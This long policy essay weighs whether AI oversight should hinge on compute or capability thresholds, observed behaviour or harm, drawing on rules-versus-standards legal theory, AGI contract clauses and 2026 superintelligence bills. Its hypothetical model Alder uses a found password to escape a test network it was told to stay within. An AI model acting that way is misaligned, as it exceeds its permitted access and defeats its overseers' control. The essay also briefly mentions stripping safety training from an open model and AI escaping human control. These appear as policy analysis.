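# Should AI oversight depend on capability thresholds or on observed behaviour?

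## Rules, standards and the things that can trigger oversight

AI oversight consists of the duties that laws, contracts and company policies place on the developers of AI systems, and the powers officials have to inspect, restrict or stop those systems. Hardly anyone wants all of it to apply to every program, so whoever drafts the law or contract has to choose a trigger, the fact that brings a duty or power into effect. People disagree about what the trigger should be for the most advanced systems. Some would use a category that a system falls into, based on a quantity of computing power, a level of ability, or the status of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others would have officials respond to what a system or its developer does. Legal scholars have argued for decades over a closely related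 choice between fixed lines and case-by-case judgment, and most of the vocabulary the AI debate needs comes from their work.

A hypothetical company trains a large language model called Alder, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company's testers then find that Alder can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. In an internal trial, an engineer gives Alder a routine repair job and tells it to stay within a closed test network. Alder comes across a password in a file and uses it to get out of the network, but does no damage. Four months after Alder's release, a criminal gang uses it to break into a hospital's records system, and the hospital cancels two weeks of surgery.

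A legislature could attach oversight to any of these facts. If it chose compute, the company would have to give the regulator a safety plan before training began, since engineers can estimate the number of operations from the design of the run. If it chose capability, the duties would start when the testers reported what the finished model could do. A trigger based on observed behaviour would bring the regulator in after the escape from the test network, and one based on harm only after the break-in at the hospital. A later trigger lets the regulator act on better evidence, but with less chance of preventing harm. The operation count gives almost no indication of whether Alder is dangerous, and a regulator who waits for the break-in to confirm it can no longer prevent the break-in.

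### From arithmetic to danger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If Alder has a trillion parameters and its developers train it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 15 trillion tokens, it would be 9 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since rescinded, would cover only the larger run.

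Compute is a measurable proxy for what the law is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) explains that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. The paper warns that definitions that stack proxies in this way are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models. Compute thresholds are practical, however, because a company can measure its compute, an inspector can verify the figure, and both can estimate it before training starts. Parameter count and training data size have the same advantages, though *Legal Considerations* reports that compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate.

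A model's capability does not determine its risk. The skill that lets Alder attack a hospital would also let the hospital's own engineers find the flaw first. How much danger the skill creates depends on who can use the model, what safeguards restrict them, and how Alder tends to act when its instructions leave it a choice. Capability is also hard to measure. Developers can test for it only after training, and standardised test sets (benchmarks) capture the abilities of a general-purpose model poorly. Some researchers have proposed defining the regulated class by risk instead, which would let a law exempt a capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is even harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions another possible measure, the number of people who use a model, which gives some indication of how far a fault could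 spread but little of how bad it would be.

Capability, behaviour and harm are easy to confuse. Capability is what a system can do, observed behaviour is what it has done, and harm is the injury or loss that people suffer. Inferences between them mostly work in only one direction. Alder's escape proves that it can escape, but a year without an escape would not prove that it can't, and being able to escape does not show that it will. Testers measuring capability also watch behaviour, but they ask the model to do as well as it can. In a propensity test, they leave the model free to choose and record what it tends to do.

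An AI system can also cause harm without misbehaving. At the hospital, Alder did what its user asked, so a behavioural trigger limited to disobedience would have missed the worst event in the story. Even a chatbot with little capability can kill a patient by giving the wrong dose. A legislature that picks one of these triggers will therefore miss cases that another would have caught, however carefully it words the rule.

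### Rules, standards and the misfit between them and their purposes

After choosing which fact triggers oversight, lawmakers still have to decide how much to settle in advance. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because lawmakers fix its content beforehand, and a driver can read it off a sign. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a police officer or a judge decides what it requires in each case. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), an introduction for law students, uses the terms "bright lines" and "fuzzy lines", and gives the "reasonable person" test in the law of civil wrongs as an example of a norm that constrains without a sharp boundary.

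The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer recounts in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) how Montana replaced its numerical speed limits in the 1990s with a standard that required only that people drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. Drivers, officers and judges had widely different ideas of prudence, so enforcement varied, and the state's Supreme Court struck the requirement down as too vague. Most legal norms lie somewhere between precise rules and open-ended standards. For example, an instruction to turn on the lights at dusk is vaguer than a speed limit but much more definite than a duty of care.

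Schauer's account of rules in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) explains why people so often complain about them. A rule rests on a generalisation. For example, lawmakers want only responsible people to drive but cannot test everyone's character, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. The age limit is over-inclusive for its purpose because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, as worded, allows a bear.

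Schauer sees this misfit as inherent in rules. The sign is a rule because the staff follow it even where it misfires. If they waved in every quiet dog and turned away every noisy pig, they would be applying the purpose directly and treating the sign as a rule of thumb. Schauer calls a generalisation "entrenched" when people follow it even in the cases where it misfires. As Judith Wagner DeCew noted in a review of his book on the subject, he does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective, though each awkward case raises the question of whether to keep or revise them. So a critic who shows that a compute threshold catches a harmless weather model, or misses a small model that specialises in breaking into computers, has shown only that the threshold is a rule. The critic must also show that its errors are worse than those of the alternative.

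Schauer adds that people see one kind of error as easier to repair than the other. A doorman who lets the guide dog in seems to claim little authority, but one who uses the sign to keep out bears is extending the prohibition beyond its words. Similarly, an AI regulator that exempted a harmless model above the threshold would seem lenient, but one that placed duties on a dangerous model below it would seem to be making new law, and the company's lawyers would probably argue this in court.

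The usual reason for accepting this misfit is predictability, since a driver who knows the speed limit knows how to obey it. Schauer thinks that people often overstate this benefit, and he relies on two others. One is that rules can prevent mistakes by officials. Officials who can set a rule aside whenever it seems wrong will sometimes misjudge, and their misjudgments may do more damage in total than the rule's own errors would have done. Schauer claims only that nobody can dismiss this possibility in advance.

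Schauer's other argument is about who should decide. He imagines a police officer who concludes, after honest reflection, that tapping a suspect's phone without a court order would do more good than harm in this case. She may be right, but many people, including Schauer, would say the decision should not be hers. A rule denies the person applying it the power to revise it. With AI, the worry would be that an agency relaxes its demands for companies with powerful friends, or tightens them for companies without.

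Rules also save skilled labour. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer compares a customs inspector who has to decide whether a product is "meat" with one who has to decide whether it is "unsafe". The first decision takes only a moment and little training. Similarly, an auditor with access to the records can check whether a training run passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but judging whether a model is dangerous takes specialists, few of whom work for governments.

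### Counting the costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) developed a general theory in which rules and standards differ in when the work of defining them is done. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or agencies give a standard its content afterwards.

To write a good rule, lawmakers have to investigate beforehand which conduct is harmful and under what conditions. The people affected, their advisers and the enforcers can then look up the answer. A standard such as "reasonable care" takes lawmakers very little work to write, but everyone who applies it has to do some of that investigation each time. Lawmakers do the drafting once, while the work of applying the law recurs with every use, so the form that takes less work overall depends on how often the law is used. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to find out what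 the law demands, and so to act on it, when finding out is easier.

Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $10 to write and $10 each time. After two uses, the rule has cost $102 and the standard $30. After ten, both have cost $110. After a hundred, the rule has cost $200 and the standard $1,010. Speed limits are far better written as rules, because millions of drivers apply them every day.

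Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If five of them each face the question once a year, the first year costs 105 under the rule and 60 under the standard, and the totals are equal only after two years. AI changes fast, so lawmakers may have to redraft the rule before then and pay the drafting cost again. *Legal Considerations* describes how the United States restricted exports of supercomputers above a certain speed in the 1990s. Ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Judged only by how often the question arises, frontier AI seems better suited to standards.

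That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a use. Court cases are rare and developers are few, but companies take legal advice long before anyone sues them, and Kaplow's analysis includes the work advisers do to predict how a court or agency will apply a standard. If each of the five companies needs advice ten times a year, on training runs, internal trials and releases, there are fifty uses in the first year, and the rule has the lower total, at 150 against 510 for the standard.

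The simple sum also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the rule misclassifies one model in five, because compute is a loose proxy, while officials applying the standard misjudge one in ten. If each mistake costs 50, the rule's cost per use rises from 1 to 11 and the standard's from 10 to 15, which moves the break-even point from ten uses to between 22 and 23. If each mistake costs 500, the figures become 101 and 60, and the rule never becomes cheaper. If the two error rates are swapped and each mistake still costs 500, the rule is cheaper from the second use onwards. Where a single mistake could be very expensive, as people on both sides of the AI debate tend to assume, drafting costs and the number of developers hardly matter compared with which method makes fewer and smaller errors.

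Lawmakers may also not know enough to write a good rule, however much they spend on it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *From Principles to Rules*. They write about what developers should have to do once a law covers them, but their reasoning also applies to triggers. They advise regulators to start with broad principles, for instance that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to monitor compliance closely, and to build expertise urgently. The requirements should probably become more specific as knowledge grows, and some could be specific from the start.

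Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and concede that anyone who rejects them may have reason to prefer more rules. Two of the assumptions look weak. The first is that regulators, whose expertise the chapter takes to be limited, are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second is that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices, even though the chapter also assumes that their incentives diverge from the public interest. Such developers can interpret broad principles to suit themselves, so the advice depends heavily on the close oversight it calls for, and where oversight is thin, relying on a principle amounts to trusting the developer's own judgment.

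### How the two forms drift together

The choice between a rule and a standard is not quite final, because exceptions push rules towards standards. A speed limit with an exception for ambulances is still a rule, but if the exception covered "any driver with a good reason", drivers could contest every ticket by arguing that their reason was good. US federal sentencing moved partway from rules towards standards. Congress backed precise guidelines because judges had been giving very different sentences for the same crimes, and the Supreme Court later softened the guidelines, which gave judges back some of their discretion.

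Precedents and official guidance push standards towards rules. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court gave police officers something close to a script, which they now read from a card. It could instead have told lower courts to ask, case by case, whether a suspect had confessed voluntarily. Schauer calls this shift "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005).

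American competition law has moved in both directions between standards and rules. The statute forbids contracts "in restraint of trade", a very vague phrase. In 1911 the Supreme Court adopted a flat rule that manufacturers could not dictate shops' resale prices. In 2007 it abolished that rule and went back to judging such arrangements by their effects.

Hardening changes Kaplow's calculation. If five decisions under the standard in the example above settle most of the open points and cut its cost per use from 10 to 2, the rule then needs fifty uses to break even instead of ten. But those five disputes have to happen first, which may take years in a field with very few developers. The small number of developers therefore slows hardening, even though it favours standards on Kaplow's simplest criterion. An agency can speed up hardening by publishing guidance, but it then bears much of the cost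 of writing a rule.

The drift is rarely complete. Schauer describes American judges as giving rules presumptive force. A judge follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and looks only briefly for such reasons rather than reopening the whole question each time. A company that wants an exemption from such a rule therefore starts at a disadvantage, which it would not under a standard. Legislators can also combine a rule with a standard from the start. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high impact capabilities", a vague term, and presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes a precise figure.

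### Two choices that people mistake for one

Choosing which fact triggers oversight does not settle whether the law takes the form of a rule or a standard, although debates about AI law often pair capability with bright lines and behaviour with judgment. *General Characteristics of Rules*, a later restatement by Kaplow (2012), separates even the precision of a legal command from when officials supply the detail. Each of the four facts about Alder could be the basis for a precise rule or a vague standard. The wordings below are illustrations, except for the phrase from the AI Act.

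| Trigger | As a precise rule | As a vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | An exceptionally large amount of compute for its time |
| Capability | A score of 80% or more on a named test of breaking into computers | "High impact capabilities" |
| Observed behaviour | The developer must report within 15 days any case in which a model leaves its test network | The developer must respond appropriately to alarming conduct by a model |
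| Harm | Any death, or losses above $1 million | Serious harm to the public |

A single bill can also combine a rule with a standard. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. According to *Legal Considerations*, it covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP and also any model with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to be as capable as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. Both tests involve compute, but a company can settle only the first by calculation.

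Behavioural triggers also need thresholds. A duty to report incidents, for example, has to specify who must report and what counts as an incident. Bommasani and colleagues include incident reporting, disclosure and outside assessment among the measures that require policymakers to set thresholds. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and advise lawmakers to include ways to replace the metric as well as update the number.

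A rule's breadth is also separate from its precision. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* illustrates this with insects, a category that includes trillions of creatures but very few borderline cases, and heroism, which is rare and has hardly any agreed boundary. A duty on every company that sells an AI product to report any death within 15 days would be broad and precise. A duty on the three largest developers to act responsibly would be narrow but vague enough for their lawyers to dispute its meaning for years.

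## AGI and superintelligence as legal categories

Some legislators and campaigners want the most drastic powers over AI to depend on whether a system counts as AGI or, in other proposals, as superintelligence, which usually means that it surpasses people rather than just matching them. Their best argument is that such a system would differ in kind from less capable ones. People supervise an ordinary program by checking its work, correcting it and, if necessary, switching it off. That works only if they can understand what the program is doing and it cannot outwit them. A system better than its supervisors at planning, persuasion and programming might meet neither condition, and then another audit or a longer safety report would not restore control.

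Voters can understand a law that draws the line at AGI or superintelligence. Few people have an opinion on 10²⁶ operations, but most could answer Senator Bernie Sanders, who asked in an interview whether we really want a superintelligence that could escape human control once it is smarter than we are (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Supporters of a ban also need to be able to name what they want banned. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned in the United Kingdom, says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

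Emergency powers also seem to fit a category better than a scale. Governments usually take such powers by declaring a war or an epidemic, so that everyone knows when the powers begin. Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have officials prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Nationalisation would be hard to apply gradually as benchmark scores rise.

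All of this assumes that someone can tell when a system belongs to the category. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years under a contract that depended on that judgment.

### A contract that ran until AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. The programmer Simon Willison traces the history of their agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. "Most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and a system could outperform people on quality but not on cost.

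In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had set a more concrete definition in an undisclosed agreement the previous year. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange definition of intelligence, because a brilliant system might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply, and a narrow advertising tool might earn a fortune. It makes more sense as a commercial term, since it preserved Microsoft's rights until the investors could expect their money. Despite the dollar figure, somebody would have had to forecast profits to apply the test, because it required only that the systems be able to generate them.

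Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The companies had opposing interests in the panel's decision, because OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed. Microsoft did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply in its announcement. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies added only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

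Two months later the companies amended the agreement again, and the announcement by Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI or the panel.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through cloud services | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any provider's cloud |
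| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Verge came to the same conclusion. This is hard to dispute for the payments and the exclusive rights, but less certain for the research methods.

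Microsoft and OpenAI, which have excellent lawyers and are tied by a Microsoft shareholding worth about $135 billion, replaced AGI with calendar dates in their contract. That counts against AGI as a legal term, but the contract is only partly comparable to legislation. Dates could replace AGI there because the contract divided money. A legislature that fears losing control of a system cannot put a date in the statute, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

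Another clause in the October 2025 terms is closer to the problem a legislature faces. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to build its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds set far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The companies chose to measure compute because the limit had to work during development, before any panel could have ruled.

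### Scoring general intelligence

If the problem is vagueness, measurement might solve it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", based largely on the share of skilled adults that a system outperforms. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors went further and proposed a single score, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes. Under their definition, a system is AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to divide human intelligence into broad abilities, they adapt human tests to assess AI systems in ten domains. These include mathematics, reading and writing, and long-term memory storage (the ability to retain what one has learned). The results are combined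 into a score from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 58%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither score reflects the current frontier. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. The models of 2025 did well in mathematics, reading and writing but scored close to zero on long-term memory storage, so they had to relearn the context of a task in every new conversation.

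Because GPT-5's profile is so uneven, its total depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. If each of the ten domains is worth 10 points and GPT-5 gets none for long-term memory, its 58 points come from the other nine, where it averages 64%. A legislature that left memory out of the test would score GPT-5 at 64%, while one that considered memory essential and gave it 30% of the total would score the model at 45%.

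The cut-off matters as much as the weighting. A later system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory would score 90% with equal weights, 100% if memory were left out and 70% if memory had a weight of 30%. If the law set the threshold for AGI at 85%, this system would qualify under the first two schemes but not the third. At 95%, it would qualify only if memory were left out. If the law instead required a pass in all ten domains, the system would not qualify, because it scores zero for memory.

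Psychologists cannot settle these choices by testing more carefully, because the choices depend on what the law is for. Once a legislature had made them, though, an inspector could apply the resulting score without much discretion, so the score could be a true bright line. Putting that line in a useful place is harder. The argument from a change in kind works best if the abilities that make a system hard to control arrive together, and the uneven profile weakens it. If those abilities arrive years apart, a system could become very dangerous in one field long before its average score reached any plausible cut-off. For example, Alder, the hypothetical model that a criminal gang used to attack a hospital, did not need long-term memory for the break-in.

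A defender of the category can reply that its purpose is to catch systems that could escape human control altogether, not to address break-ins. The missing ability, memory, may decide whether a system could do this. A system that forgets everything between conversations would struggle to pursue its own plan for a year, and it might change abruptly once it could remember. This is a reasonable guess, but it supports a threshold based on memory or independent action rather than on an average of ten abilities.

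### Drafting a ban

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would attach the most severe consequences to the category. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, gives two definitions, and it would be illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either. The first covers any system that exhibits, or could easily be modified to exhibit, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of the system. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

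The first definition is wider than the bill's title suggests, because the word "match" includes systems that only equal people, which Hendrycks and his co-authors would call AGI. Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both miss this and describe the test as *exceeding* human cognition, which would make the ban much narrower. The summary also does not specify which humans count, or how many domains make a broad range. A prosecutor could argue that a model which excels at mathematics, reading and writing already matches most people over a broad range, and the defence would answer that it cannot remember what happened last week. The penalty would be prison, and American courts sometimes strike down laws this vague, as happened with Montana's requirement that driving be "reasonable and prudent".

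The second definition avoids the comparison with people, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it, because that would require letting the system try to disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to infer the ability from lesser ones, and reasonable experts could disagree about the inference until it was too late to act on it.

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, had criticised definitions of the second type a year earlier in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She argues that a ban on whatever could lead to human extinction cannot take effect until the damage is done, when no one is left to enforce it. Strictly, that is true only of a ban that waits for extinction to occur. A ban on systems that *could* cause extinction applies earlier in principle, but a regulator would have to prove the danger before it appeared, so her objection still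 holds in practice.

She also answers the objection that courts handle fuzzy definitions all the time. Society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, she argues, but not one about a system that could end civilisation. She adds that a ban would probably take the form of product-safety law, as the EU's AI Act does, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. She expects companies to avoid the ban as multinationals avoid tax. Multinationals do it legally, with audited books to prove it, and still escape perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to collect. An AGI ban that companies avoided to the same degree would be useless.

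She proposes banning precursors, the specific abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, and holding developers liable for breaching the ban whatever their intentions. Her model is nuclear arms control, where treaties and inspection regimes use figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, rather than referring to weapons that might end humanity. For AI, in the post's summary on the forum LessWrong, she suggests abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations.

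Sanders and Casar moved some way in this direction. Roll Call reports that their bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These are more specific than "superintelligence", but inspectors have no measure of deception comparable to weighing plutonium. Taken literally, any chatbot that can bluff at cards has the capacity to deceive humans. Hernandez's programme still needs thresholds comparable to the 8 kg for plutonium, and finding them is harder than naming the precursors.

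Two readers replied to her post with opposing views. One pointed to a proposal to ban training any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Such a ban would be easy to apply. It would outlaw Alder, whose training compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is twelve times the limit, and nobody would have to decide whether Alder is an AGI. The commenter conceded that the limits could prove far too strict or, if algorithms improved enough, too lax, but preferred to err on the side of caution. Hernandez expects that policymakers left to themselves would choose compute thresholds, and that developers would then optimise against them.

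The other reader, who works in Tokyo, challenged the tax comparison. According to this reader, Japan's tax authority punishes companies that go right up to the legal limit far more readily than its Western counterparts do, and it can do so because it keeps that limit ambiguous. Officials decide when violating the spirit of the law counts as breaking it. They publish answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but don't consider themselves bound by an answer that a company exploits in bad faith. The reader admitted that this invites corruption and instability, and credited the authority's professionalism with preventing both.

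The second reply exposes a weakness in Hernandez's argument. Aggressive tax avoidance is possible largely because tax law is full of precise lines, so the example supports vagueness at least as well as precision. However, the Japanese method depends on an agency that companies already respect and that sees many cases. A new AI regulator would have neither, and one person's professional experience is weak evidence that the method works even for tax. Hernandez argues more convincingly that the trigger must come before the harm than that it must be exact.

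### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, President Trump applied almost the same term to AI in general. His executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". He had said the previous week that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

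For now, the change affects only vocabulary. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that agencies are to use the new term in future letters, websites, reports and similar documents, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. In the order, Super Intelligence covers what a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters, which most offices have used for decades. Within the same week, people in Washington had also used the term for a machine whose makers might go to prison for 20 years.

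The order may have legal effects later. It directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he had 60 days, which ended on 28 November. Only Congress can enact his proposal, and the coverage of federal law stays the same until it does. But Wiley warns that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws and industry standards.

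Loose official usage could also influence judges. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from how experts use them. If Congress regulated "superintelligence" without defining it carefully, lawyers could cite years of government documents that used the word for AI of any kind.

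On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and that should stop it from breaking into systems unintentionally
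- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members who receive the others' reports

These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so no one has to decide whether a model is superintelligent, despite the accord's title. They are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

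### Who makes the finding

An AGI designation would look like a bright-line rule to outsiders, because once an authorised body had announced that a system was AGI, anyone could tell which duties applied. The difficulty is in making the designation, which requires the same open judgment as applying a standard. The body has to choose which abilities matter, which people to compare the system with and what evidence to accept. AGI resembles Schauer's example of heroism more than his example of insects, because it would be rare and people disagree about its boundary.

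The important terms of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which included a panel, were mostly procedural. They covered who could declare AGI, who could check the declaration and what happened if nobody made one. Without a declaration, the research rights would end in 2030. A statute would need similar provisions, and more, because a government body would face heavier pressure than a commercial panel. A finding of AGI could close a company or bring it under state control. Officials would therefore have strong reasons to delay it, while a government that wanted control of the company would have strong reasons to hurry, and a vague test would make it easier to do either.

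Hawley's bill avoids some of this difficulty by relying less on the category. It requires developers of "advanced" systems to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over materials such as code and training data on request. Those who refuse could be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill treats superintelligence only as something for officials to assess and plan for. Its "seems likely" standard is vague, but a mistake would lead officials to prepare unnecessary options rather than send someone to prison.

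Other legislators have addressed the same danger without making AGI or superintelligence a legal category. A bill of March 2026 quotes a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. But according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres, which inspectors can identify by sight. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Officials would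 still have to judge whether a system could cause such harm, but they would not first have to settle whether it was generally intelligent, which weakens the claim that an emergency power needs AGI as its trigger.

OpenAI once had a contract that ran until AGI, but its leaders now talk about degrees of intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Someone would have to define and measure the steps, which is no easier than defining AGI. But a mistake about one step would misplace only one set of safeguards, rather than leave a dangerous system with none, as a mistake about a single threshold could.

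## The case for capability thresholds

Several laws already set thresholds well below AGI or superintelligence, and the leading AI companies have set their own. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, measured directly or through its training compute. A developer whose model crosses one takes on extra duties, even if the model has never done anything wrong.

Defenders of capability thresholds argue mainly that they let regulators act before anyone has observed a model misbehaving. Alder, the hypothetical model in the hospital attack, had only one recorded act of misconduct before its release, when it escaped from the test network during a trial. If the company had skipped that trial, it would have had no misconduct to report, but a regulator who judged Alder by its abilities could still have required safeguards before release.

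A clean record is even less informative if abilities appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10²² FLOP, scores jumped well above chance and kept rising with scale. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because a model may improve steadily at each step of a calculation while the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer.

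All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for safety. Suppose an attack takes ten independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Anyone watching only for completed attacks would have had almost no warning, but testers who measured each step would have seen the model improving steadily. This is a reason to test abilities rather than wait for attacks.

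Developers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone can download them and run a copy. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting its own model can monitor users, cut off abusers, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute. After the first attack with such a model, a regulator could punish the attacker but could not recall the model.

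Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies sort AI systems into three tiers of access, with the most capable systems available only to vetted organisations. A large training run could move a system into a higher tier, but a small one would not be enough to place it in a lower tier.

### Why fix the line in advance

A company can prepare for a threshold it knows about in advance. If it expects to cross a compute threshold, it can hire testers and tighten security while it is still designing the model. A threshold based on test scores gives less notice, but the company at least knows which abilities to test for. If its duties depended on misconduct by the model, it might first learn of them during an emergency.

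Thresholds also exempt small developers. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10²² FLOP uses one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10²⁶, so it can tell without legal advice that it is exempt. The exemption assumes that dangerous models will come from large developers. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

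*The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests why the exemption could be reasonable even if small developers eventually catch up. If the largest training runs produce a dangerous ability first, careful developers and governments have some time to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. A compute threshold that covers the first models with an ability would then be useful even if it misses the cheaper ones that follow. This depends on new abilities appearing first in the largest runs, and on somebody using the time to study them and prepare.

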